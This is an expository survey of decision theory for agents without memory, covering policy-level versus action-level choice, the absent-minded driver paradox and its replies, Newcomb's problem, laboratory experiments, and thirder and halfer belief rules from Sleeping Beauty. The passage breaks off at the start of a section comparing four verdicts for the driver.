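# Decision theories for agents without memory: choosing policies and choosing actions

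## Policies, actions and the two ways of doing without memory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a number (a utility) to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability under each option, and picks the option with the largest total. The rule does not specify whether the options are actions or policies. An agent makes an action-level choice when it ranks the actions open to it now, given its present beliefs. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible observation. An agent makes a policy-level choice when it ranks whole policies by expected utility and then does what the best one prescribes.

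Both procedures lead to the same behaviour when the agent has a good memory and the world does not react to how it decides. They can lead to different behaviour when the agent forgets, when several copies of it act without knowing which copy they are, or when somebody predicts what it will do. Game theorists have worked on forgetful agents since the 1950s, and philosophers have argued about agents whose choices are predicted since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969.

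### Trees, information sets and policies

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. The version here follows *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), the starting point for most later work on forgetful agents. Play begins at the root and runs along the branches to an end point, which has a payoff. At every node before the end, either the agent chooses a branch or chance selects one with fixed probabilities. The agent's nodes are divided into information sets, which are groups of nodes the agent cannot tell apart. The agent always knows which information set it is in, but if the set holds several nodes, it can only form beliefs about which of them it has reached.

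A policy is defined on information sets rather than individual nodes, so it cannot prescribe "left" at one node and "right" at another that the agent can't tell apart from the first. A pure policy assigns one action to each information set. A randomising policy, or behavioural strategy, assigns probabilities to the actions at each set, and the agent makes a fresh draw every time play enters the set.

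To find what a policy π is worth, take an end point z and multiply the probabilities of all the moves on the path to it, chance's moves and the agent's own. The product is the reach probability P(z | π). The policy's expected utility is then

U(π) = Σ P(z | π) · u(z),

where the sum runs over all end points and u(z) is the payoff at z. This is the ex ante value, the value as judged before any observation, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one that makes it largest. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, stress that U is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. That fact does a good deal of work below.

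The decision tree does not specify when the agent decides. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that at an information set the agent may be making a decision or carrying out one it made earlier. Under perfect recall it makes no difference which reading one takes, which may be why few people had asked.

### Perfect recall, imperfect recall and absentmindedness

Piccione and Rubinstein define an agent's experience at a node as the sequence of information sets and actions on the way there. A problem has perfect recall if all nodes in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise it has imperfect recall.

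Suppose an agent sets one switch to left or right, then does the same with a second switch. The agent gets 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for a mismatch. There are three decision nodes: the first switch, the second switch after a left, and the second switch after a right. If the agent remembers its first choice, each node is its own information set, so the problem has perfect recall and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure policies.

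Now suppose the agent forgets how it set the first switch. The two nodes at the second switch merge into one information set although the experiences that lead to them differ, so recall is imperfect, and four pure policies remain. The agent can still plan to set both switches right and collect 2, but it can no longer make the second setting depend on the first. This matters if it randomises. An agent that tosses one coin before it starts and remembers the result, which is itself a piece of memory, matches the switches every time and averages 1.5. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at each switch matches them only half the time and averages 0.75. This difference disappears with perfect recall. Harold Kuhn proved that an agent with perfect recall can achieve by randomising at each choice whatever it can achieve by randomising in advance, a theorem that Hillas and Kvasov restate in *Backward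 Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*.

Absentmindedness is the special case of imperfect recall in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three nodes, which one can picture as three identical doors along a corridor. At each door the agent leaves or continues, and it cannot tell whether it has stood at such a door before. Leaving by the third door pays 10, walking past all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. All three nodes belong to one information set, so a policy is just a probability c of continuing, with the value

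U = 10c²(1 − c) + c³.

Always continuing yields 1 and always leaving yields 0. The best policy continues with probability 20/27, about 0.74, and is worth about 1.83, so this agent does strictly better by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to John Isbell, prove that only absentmindedness can make randomising strictly better in a one-agent problem. If no path crosses an information set twice, U is linear in the probabilities at that set, so it reaches a maximum where one action has probability 1. Absentmindedness introduces squares and cubes of these probabilities, so the maximum can lie at probabilities between 0 and 1.

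Hillas and Kvasov trace perfect recall to Kuhn's papers of 1950 and 1953, which defined a game so that no path meets an information set twice. Isbell dropped that requirement in 1957 and called the wider class "nonlinear" games, forty years before Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the word "absentmindedness". Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, follow Klaus Ritzberger in splitting perfect recall into three independent requirements: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and its past, present and future have an unambiguous order. The agent with the switches forgets what it did. In the corridor, the order is ambiguous because the same information set lies both before and after itself. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* points out the oddity that the agent at a door must consider it possible that it is at a later door, although a choice available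 at this same information set would have ruled that out.

These problems can arise even when nobody's memory fails. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who has a perfect picture of every junction but cannot work out that this one is the seventeenth. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members share one goal, act at different moments and cannot pass on all they know, so its standing instructions are the policy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues add programs that must delete private data after use, and many running copies of one program that share no memory.

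Joseph Halpern noticed a gap in the model in 1997, and *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* discusses it. If the agent always knows which policy it is following and may switch policies midway, it could be following different policies at two nodes of the same information set. It could then tell the nodes apart, and the information set would not correctly describe what it knows.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

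Two theories of action-level choice dominate the philosophical literature, and Newcomb's problem is the standard case on which they disagree. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a version in which an agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A powerful predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing.

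An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on being chosen. Such an agent one-boxes, because it expects $1,000,000 if it one-boxes, since the predictor will probably have foreseen this, and only $1,000 if it two-boxes.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. When the agent chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty, and the choice cannot change that. If the agent's probability that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes.

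At the policy level, the question is what the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and the usual answer is one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues point out that for an agent that counts only causal effects, the answer depends on when it commits and how the predictor works. If the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, a later commitment cannot influence it, and CDT still favours two-boxing. They therefore evaluate policies evidentially, letting the box's contents vary with the policy. From here on, "ex ante optimal" has this meaning in Newcomb's problem.

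### Evidence that is gone and evidence that is set aside

An agent can do without a piece of evidence in two ways. It may no longer have the evidence, or it may have it but not let it change how much weight each possible world gets. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, takes the second approach. The agent chooses a policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation, and uses observations only to look up what that policy prescribes. People sometimes describe this, misleadingly, as choosing as if one had forgotten what one saw. A small bet shows how the two differ.

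Somebody tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. A lamp then lights up red or green. After heads it shows red with probability 0.8, and after tails it shows green with probability 0.8. The agent bets on heads or tails and wins 10 if it is right. The agent has four pure policies.

| Policy | Ex ante value | Agent that has forgotten the colour | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on red, tails on green | 8 | not available | available |
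| Tails on red, heads on green | 2 | not available | available |
| Always heads | 5 | available | available |
| Always tails | 5 | available | available |

Forgetting reduces the set of policies available to an agent. If it must bet after forgetting the colour, it has one information set instead of two, and the highest value it can achieve is 5. An updateless agent can still choose from the full set. When it sees red, it recalls that "heads on red, tails on green" has the highest value under the prior and bets on heads, using the colour only to look up what the policy prescribes.

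Forgetting reduces the number of available policies much more when decisions repeat. Murphy (2000), in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, reviews repeated decision processes in which the agent sees only a partial signal of the true state. If each action can depend only on the current observation, an agent with |A| actions and |Y| observations has |A| to the power |Y| pure policies, however long the process lasts. Someone who plays the lamp bet on two days and remembers nothing therefore has 2² = 4 pure policies. If they remember the first day's colour on the second day, they face six distinguishable situations, two on the first day and four on the second, and have 2⁶ = 64. Murphy also reports that when actions depend only on the current observation, the best pure policy can do arbitrarily worse than a randomising one, which is consistent with the corridor example.

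Forgetting and updatelessness can occur together or separately. An updateless agent may have a perfect memory. The agent in the corridor has forgotten how many doors it has passed, but it can still update in the ordinary way when it finds itself at a door. Much of the dispute over such cases is about how the agent should update.

### Why the two levels ordinarily agree

In the lamp bet, an agent that sees red and updates by Bayes' rule assigns heads a probability of 0.8, so betting on heads has an expected value of 8 and betting on tails 2. An updateless agent uses the prior probabilities of the joint events, 0.4 for heads with red and 0.1 for tails with red. Seeing red therefore contributes 4 to a policy's expected value if the policy bets on heads in that case, and 1 if it bets on tails. Both agents bet on heads, because the updateless agent's values are the updating agent's multiplied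 by 0.5, the prior probability of red, and multiplying both options by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

The general argument has the same shape. Take any information set X and split a policy's ex ante value into what comes from paths that miss X and what comes from paths through it:

U(π) = (value from paths that miss X) + Σ P(h | π) · V(h, π),

where the sum runs over the nodes h in X, and V(h, π) is the expected payoff from h onwards. With perfect recall, the agent's own earlier actions are the same on the way to every node in X. The reach probability therefore factors into P(h | π) = A(π) · c(h). Here A(π) is the probability that the policy takes those earlier actions, and c(h) is the product of the chance moves that lead to h.

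By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability of being at h, given that it is in X, is c(h) divided by the sum of c over X. A(π) cancels, so this belief does not depend on the policy. The choice at X cannot change the probability of reaching X, because under perfect recall no path passes through X twice. Any later information set that can follow X can be reached only through X, because its nodes must share an experience that includes X. So changing the plan at X and afterwards leaves A(π), every c(h) and the paths that miss X unchanged. It can change only the expected payoff given X. An optimal π therefore remains optimal after the agent updates on being in X, since any continuation with a higher expected payoff there would also raise U(π).

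Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if, at every information set that play reaches, no other plan for the remainder has a higher expected payoff. They cite as well known that, under perfect recall, the time-consistent policies are exactly the optimal ones. An agent with perfect recall can also reach an optimal policy by choosing one action at a time, provided that each action is best even at the information sets its plan avoids. Its beliefs at those sets are well defined because they depend only on chance, but without perfect recall they may not be. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) contrasts the ex ante view with a "de se" view from the agent's current situation, and notes that the de se agent would need beliefs about an event it considers impossible.

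This argument can fail in two ways, each at a different step. The first occurs when a decision point repeats, or when the agent reaches it after forgetting how it got there. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a tree in which the agent learns the result of a chance move and later forgets it. Here is a version with illustrative payoffs. Chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets what it saw and must guess "left" or "right". A correct guess yields 3 and a wrong one yields 0. Stopping yields 2 after a left move and 0 after a right move.

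The best policy is to stop after left, go on after right, and guess "right", which has an expected payoff of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Once the agent sees that chance went left, it would rather go on and guess "left", for 3 instead of 2. But the guess belongs to an information set that spans both branches, so changing it to "left" would make it wrong after right. An agent that can revise only its present action has no reason to go on after left, since it would then guess "right" and get 0.

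Absentmindedness causes a more serious problem, because it makes beliefs depend on the policy. In the corridor, the agent reaches the three doors with probabilities 1, c and c², where c is what the agent is choosing. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so Bayes' rule no longer directly gives a belief about which door the agent is at.

The other source of trouble is a predictor, or anything else that responds to the policy other than through the agent's acts. The derivation treated every c(h) as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full depends on the policy, so changing the policy shifts weight between possible worlds, and a comparison that holds those weights fixed can give a different result. In a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by IAFF-User-111, Paul Christiano made the related point that distinguishing EDT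 or UDT from CDT requires a problem where the choice of policy supports inferences beyond its causal effects.

In Leonard Savage's classical theory of expected utility, a state of the world is a scenario that does not depend on the act. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that "being at the second intersection" is not such a state for their absent-minded driver, whose route has two exits that look alike, because whether he gets there depends on what he does at the first. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box are causally independent of the act, which seems to meet Savage's requirement, but their probability depends on the policy.

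## The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein use the story of an absent-minded driver to show that the plan an agent thinks best in advance can differ from what seems best when the time comes to act. The driver is sitting in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other, so he can't tell which one it is. He knows all this before he sets out.

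*Games and Economic Behavior* published the problem in 1997 with replies from several game theorists. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered them in the same volume, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They pointed out that the driver was not the centre of their original paper, though he drew most of the attention.

### The plan made at the bar

Both crossings belong to one information set, so the driver's policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends up at the motel with probability p². The policy is therefore worth

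U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The ex ante optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each crossing, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Always continuing yields 1, always exiting yields 0, and tossing a fair coin each time yields 1.25.

The problem is easiest to see if the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue, for a payoff of 1. When he arrives at a crossing, he reasons that under this plan he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. But his preferences are the same as before, and he has learned nothing new, because he knew in the bar that he would reach a crossing. If he then reflects that he would have exited at the first crossing too, he must conclude that he is at the first and ought to continue, which returns him to the original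 plan and the same reason to exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein find a conflict here between two principles that both seem rational. The first is that the driver should keep to an optimal plan unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should maximise expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs at the time.

### Choosing again at a crossing

In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the conflict remains even if the driver randomises. Let q be the driver's planned probability of continuing, and let α be the probability he assigns, on reaching a crossing, to its being the first. He reaches the first crossing on every trip and the second on a fraction q of trips, so Piccione and Rubinstein take α = 1/(1 + q). For the optimal plan, q = 2/3 and α = 3/5.

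Now he considers a new probability p. If he is at the first crossing, the whole journey is still ahead and p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, so p is worth 4 − 3p. Together,

V(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), and substituting for α gives p = 2/3 − q/2. The driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 now prefers 1/3. By his current estimate, the change raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But at the bar, he would calculate an expected payoff of only 1 for continuing with probability 1/3.

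The driver reaches this result by assuming that his choice of p settles what he does here and at any later crossing, and by keeping α at the value the old plan gave it. Keeping the old α is awkward, because a driver who followed the new policy would be at the first crossing with probability 3/4. If he corrects α and recalculates, the best p becomes 1/2. Repeating this gives 5/12, and the sequence converges to 4/9.

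At 4/9 the belief and the choice agree, so the driver exits with probability 5/9 and has no wish to revise. Piccione and Rubinstein had already identified this as the only time-consistent policy for the driver. In their reply, they attribute to Bart Lipman the explanation that the driver, at a crossing, assumes he will follow whatever policy he picks both now and at any later crossing. Evaluated from the bar, the policy has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the optimal 4/3 and less than he would get by tossing a coin at each crossing.

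The shortfall comes from counting one effect twice. Suppose the driver raises p slightly. At the first crossing, he becomes more likely to go on, which is worth 4 − 3p, instead of exiting for 0. At the second, which he reaches with probability p, he becomes more likely to get 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. The planner adds the two effects and gets 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p. Lipman's driver includes both effects when he imagines himself at the first crossing, since he expects to use the same p at the second. He then counts the loss at the second crossing again when he imagines himself already there. Apart from a positive factor, his sum is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9, so he exits too often.

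### Holding the other crossing fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. They hold that a driver at one crossing can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other. They add that the same reasoning is right at both crossings, and that the driver knows this.

So let p be his probability of continuing here, and let q now be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other crossing. If this is the first crossing, continuing is worth 4 − 3q and exiting is worth 0. If it is the second, p is worth 4 − 3p as before. His beliefs are 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), so his expected payoff is

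W(p, q) = [p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) = [4q + p(4 − 6q)]/(1 + q).

With q fixed, this is a straight line in p. If q is below 2/3, the factor 4 − 6q is positive and he should certainly continue. But continuing at both crossings would make q equal to 1, which is not below 2/3. If q is above 2/3, he should certainly exit, but that would make q equal to 0. Only q = 2/3 is consistent, because the factor is then zero and p = 2/3 is as good as any other choice. The factor 4 − 6q is also the slope of the planning curve U at q, so q = 2/3 is also the only value at which the planner would gain nothing from a change.

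Piccione and Rubinstein do the same calculation in their original paper. They call it the "modified multiself" approach and credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. They check that exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5 at the optimal plan, and they prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes the corresponding test in any one-agent tree. The result depends on the belief of 3/5. They note that it fails under another belief rule they consider reasonable, which divides each trip's probability equally among its crossings.

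The tie at 8/5 gives the driver no reason to abandon 2/3, but it also gives him no reason to prefer 2/3 to simply exiting, provided that he is sure of what he does at the other crossing. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, does without the planning stage. He holds that a correctly drawn decision problem never has two nodes of one information set on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who share a payoff. Each is equally likely to face the first crossing, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected payoff is

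½[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)].

The bracketed expression is the same as in Aumann, Hart and Perry's formula, so the only equilibrium in which both agents act alike is again 2/3. The game also has equilibria in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Their expected payoff is 2, since the agents get home whenever the one who continues comes first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that no policy of the original driver can achieve this payoff. They also doubt that anybody would see the driver's problem as one of two selves, each treating the other's behavior as fixed.

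Joseph Halpern keeps the planning stage and lets the driver revise his whole policy, but only at the first crossing he reaches. Then α = 1, and Piccione and Rubinstein's formula V(p) becomes the planning curve again, which peaks at 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. A driver who wants to change the plan might infer that he has not had the chance before. But he should then also draw an inference when he is content with the plan, and a contented driver could be at either crossing.

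### Whether a plan can be changed from inside

The assumption that a choice now can settle later behaviour also causes problems in trees without absentmindedness. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, illustrates this with a variant of the earlier tree in which an agent forgets a chance move and then has to guess it. His agent can take 3 at once instead of entering the gamble. If she enters, she can leave with 2 after either move. If she goes on, she gets 5 for correctly guessing "left", 6 for correctly guessing "right", and nothing for a wrong guess. Her best plan, worth 4, is to enter, leave after left, go on after right, and guess "right".

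As in the earlier tree, the plan is not time consistent, because after chance moves left she would rather go on and guess "left". Battigalli questions how she could do this, since she will have forgotten the deviation by the time she has to guess. She will have noticed nothing unusual, so she will assume she kept to her plan, infer that chance moved right, and guess "right". If the decision maker is a team and a colleague makes the guess, he will draw the same wrong conclusion.

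Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker condition, constrained time consistency. An agent who reconsiders her plan may change her present action and what she does at information sets that the plan would never have reached. Everywhere else she expects to behave as planned. He proves that every ex ante optimal policy satisfies the condition, and that with perfect recall it is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. Without perfect recall, a plan can satisfy the condition without being ex ante optimal. In his example, going on after left, leaving after right and guessing "left" does so, although it is worth only 3.5. The absent-minded driver has just one information set, and every plan reaches it. He may therefore change only his present move, so the condition again leads to Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation and to 2/3.

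Piccione and Rubinstein accept the condition for teams that cannot communicate well, but they don't think that forgetting information always means losing control. They describe an officer in the field who cannot convey the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a long report but remember the conclusion he drew from it. The agent in Battigalli's example could then remember the instruction "guess left" after forgetting the reason for it, but a tree with information sets does not specify whether she can.

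Replies to the absent-minded driver problem differ on whether there is a planning stage before play and on whether the driver can control at one moment what he will do later.

| Account | Planning stage | What a choice at a crossing settles | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein, first calculation | yes | this crossing and any later one | 1/3, after a plan of 2/3 |
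| Lipman's version | not needed | this crossing and any later one, with beliefs to match | 4/9 |
| Halpern | yes | the whole policy, but only at the first crossing | 2/3 |
| Aumann and colleagues | yes | this crossing only | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | yes | this crossing, and information sets outside the plan | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | no | one agent's own move | 2/3 |

Including a planning stage makes little difference to the recommended probability of continuing. Gilboa leaves it out and reaches the same policy as those who include it. The driver's control over his later behaviour matters much more, since every account that lets him control only his present move gives 2/3. Halpern also gets 2/3 while allowing more control, but only by fixing the driver's belief about where he is.

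### What is left of the paradox

Even when everyone agrees on 2/3, the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 at a crossing, though his policy has not changed. Grove and Halpern, whose contribution Piccione and Rubinstein summarise, observe that once he was on the road he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit, although he thought the same offer fair before he left. The values differ because the trips on which he gets home or reaches the motel contain two crossings, while the disastrous trip contains one. A belief based on how often he stands at a crossing therefore gives the better trips double weight.

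Aumann, Hart and Perry extend the point in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), where a lottery ticket that is a bad buy at the start has an expected value of $5 for a passenger at an intersection. They insist that this change in value is separate from the question of the driver's plan. At the start, the passenger's best plan is already to buy a ticket at each intersection, and buying one is still best when he gets there. So a valuation can change between the start and an intersection without giving anyone a reason to depart from his plan.

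The version without randomising is harder to dismiss. If q = 1 in Aumann, Hart and Perry's formula, the driver takes it as given that he continues at the other crossing. Exiting here is then worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he still wants to break his plan. If q = 0, he wants to continue. Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach therefore has no consistent answer unless the driver can randomise, and Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason why a definition of rational choice should require him to be able to. They consider the example most paradoxical in this case.

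Piccione and Rubinstein's reply adds a variant in which the driver really can control his later behaviour. At each crossing he runs a program that computes the rational probability of continuing. He can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with a stated probability p* whenever he reaches a crossing. If the program is rational, it seems that he should always type Y. But suppose it outputs 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier crossing. His belief that he is at the first crossing is then 3/5, and by the formula for V(p) he does better to type N for any p* between 0 and 2/3. He never has a reason to replace the program only if it exits with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that one could easily devise another test that this program would fail.

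The example answers the complaint that a choice at one crossing can never affect the next, but it only weakly supports exiting more often. A driver disposed to accept the offer of p* = 1/3 accepts it at the first crossing and averages 1 instead of 4/3. The offer looks good only if he assumes he would have turned it down earlier. If he recognises that he would have accepted it, he can infer from being asked that he is at the first crossing, where accepting is a mistake. The same circular reasoning occurs in the version without randomising. It arises because the driver treats his present choice as an exception to his own way of reasoning.

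In their first paper, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and they do not claim that the driver should exit more often. They object to the claim that only one analysis of the driver at a crossing is correct. Aumann, Hart and Perry had suggested that the driver would need something like magic to control what he does at another crossing. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for him to think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances recur. The remaining disagreement is about how a choice bears on other choices made in the same way, and the driver's decision tree does not contain the information needed to settle it.

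### Drivers in the laboratory

Three groups of experimenters have put people in the driver's position, where the first difficulty is making them forget. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics could not make people forget, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent model instead. Two people shared a payoff, and each chose without knowing whether they had the first or the second exit. When new pairs were repeatedly formed at random, behaviour strongly supported the symmetric equilibrium, which coincides with the ex ante optimal policy. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that in a second treatment of that experiment, where the same two people stayed together, pairs settled into having one person exit and the other continue. They also object that a player who shares a payoff with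 a stranger may choose differently out of concern for the stranger.

Deck and Sarangi made people forget by dividing their attention. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in noisy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a road map with three payoffs and decided whether to exit or stay, while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each map appeared twice, with the first answer applying to the first exit and the second answer to the second exit. In a memory test, the students recognised 7.53 maps out of 14 on average, where guessing would have given 7.

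One map paid 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, which is the original problem with 1 added to each payoff. The ex ante optimal policy exits with probability 1/3, but 65 per cent of the students left at the first exit. On another map, which paid 2, 5 and 3, the optimal probability is 1/4, but 77 per cent left at the first exit. Lipman's version would predict 56 per cent for the first map and 50 per cent for the other. On both maps, the students exited more often than they would have under either the optimal policy or Lipman's version.

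Other maps make it doubtful that they were following Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning. When the payoffs were 2, 5 and 4, continuing at both exits was the best choice, whether planned in advance or made at a crossing, yet 64 per cent took the first exit. When the payoffs were 1, 4 and 3, each lower by 1, only 36 per cent did, although an agent who maximises expected utility would treat the two maps alike.

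Deck and Sarangi also asked the students to plan by choosing a single instruction for both exits. On the two maps with a conflict, more than half planned to stay and then left at the first exit. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, point out that this comparison is uneven, because a student who acted twice could in effect randomise separately at each exit, which was not possible when planning.

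Their own experiment, with 144 students in Jena, allowed the same kind of randomising at both stages. Participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one at each crossing. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for both crossings of a map. In the action stage, each map came up twice and they filled a new urn each time. There was no time limit. Participants forgot because they had to make 144 decisions about similar maps, and Levati and colleagues estimate that participants recognised a repeated map only 2 to 3 per cent of the time. In half of the sessions, a random draw also decided which urn belonged to which crossing, so participants could not have known where they were even with a perfect memory.

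Ten of the payoff structures had the driver's conflict. For all ten, in all four versions of the experiment, participants put fewer "continue" balls in the urn when acting than when planning, and the difference was statistically significant in all but three comparisons. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69 per cent of its planned level where participants relied on their own forgetfulness, and to 85 per cent where the draw assigned the crossings. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts a drop, while Aumann, Hart and Perry's predicts no gap.

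But the participants may not have made either calculation. They exited more often when they guessed that they were at the second crossing, even in the sessions where the guess was no better than chance. On one map, exiting at once was clearly best, but continuing would have been better for somebody who knew he was at the second crossing. Some participants leaned towards continuing on this map. Levati and colleagues suggest that people partly act as if they knew where they were. Everybody also planned before acting, so the order of the stages may explain some of the gap.

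Results like these show that people who have time to think really are tempted to depart from the plan, which matters when deciding whether an absent-minded person or organisation needs a means of commitment. They can't show that departing from it is rational. A driver who continues with the same probability at both crossings does worse on average than the plan whenever that probability is below 2/3, whatever his reasoning. The experimenters also settled the point on which the theorists disagree by making each urn in the action stage in Jena govern only one crossing, as Aumann, Hart and Perry assume. Participants still exited more than they had planned. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation would have been wrong about what each urn controlled, unless participants took how they filled one urn as evidence of how they would fill the other.

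## Which beliefs make the best action match the best policy

Most of those who disagreed about what the driver's choice determines still agreed that, under the optimal plan, he has a 3/5 probability of being at the first crossing, but that number is also open to dispute. Choosing at the level of actions requires a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for evaluating actions. With two candidates for each rule, there are four combinations, and only two of them lead the driver back to the ex ante optimal policy.

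### Sleeping Beauty and the two belief rules

The philosopher Adam Elga brought the question about belief to wide attention in 2000 with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin out of her sight. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which waking it is. How probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

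Thirders answer 1/3 and halfers answer 1/2. In a decision tree, the three possible wakings form one information set, and two of them lie on the same path, so Beauty is absentminded in the technical sense. Piccione and Rubinstein had already analysed a tree of this shape in 1997, without the Sleeping Beauty story.

The usual argument for 1/2 is that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and has learned nothing relevant since, because she was certain to wake up however the coin landed. The usual argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, one third of the wakings would follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein also derive 1/3 from ordinary updating. Suppose there are four equally likely combinations of coin and day: heads on Monday, heads on Tuesday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves three equally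 likely possibilities.

Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, mentions a complication for the principle that beliefs should not change without relevant evidence. By Monday evening, Beauty may be nearly certain that the sky is overcast on Monday or Tuesday, because she has seen the clouds. On Tuesday morning she has forgotten them and is much less sure, although she has learned nothing relevant to the weather. Her memory loss makes her violate the principle at some point. Schwarz denies that this undermines using the principle between Sunday and Monday, when she has forgotten nothing.

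Both answers extend to every decision tree. Generalised thirding weights each node of an information set X by its reach probability under the policy π:

P_GT(h | X) = P(h | π) / Σ P(h′ | π),

where the sum runs over all nodes h′ in X. The denominator is the expected number of visits to X, which can exceed 1. Play reaches each of Beauty's three wakings with probability 1/2, so she expects 3/2 wakings and gives each one a probability of 1/3. Philosophers know a close relative of this rule as the self-indication assumption.

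Generalised double-halving starts with complete histories. If P(X | π) is the probability that play visits X at least once, then each history z that passes through X gets

P_GDH(z | X) = P(z | π) / P(X | π),

and every other history gets 0. The agent then divides the probability of a history evenly among the points in it where X occurs. Beauty gives 1/2 to the waking after heads and 1/4 to each of the wakings after tails. The "double" refers to what happens if somebody tells her it is Monday. Both histories contain a Monday waking, so she still gives heads 1/2. A halfer who merely struck out Tuesday and rescaled would move to 2/3.

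Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both rules, calling them "consistency" and "Z-consistency", and said they had no firm view about which was right. The rules differ only when a path can pass through the same information set more than once.

### Four verdicts for the driver

Let q be the driver's expected probability of continuing at a crossing, and p the probability of continuing that he is now considering. Under CDT, his choice of p leaves q unchanged at the other crossing. Under EDT, choosing p is evidence that he uses p at both crossings, so he sets q equal to p before he evaluates the choice.

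CDT with thirding is the calculation by Aumann and colleagues, in which 2/3 is the only policy the driver has no reason to leave.

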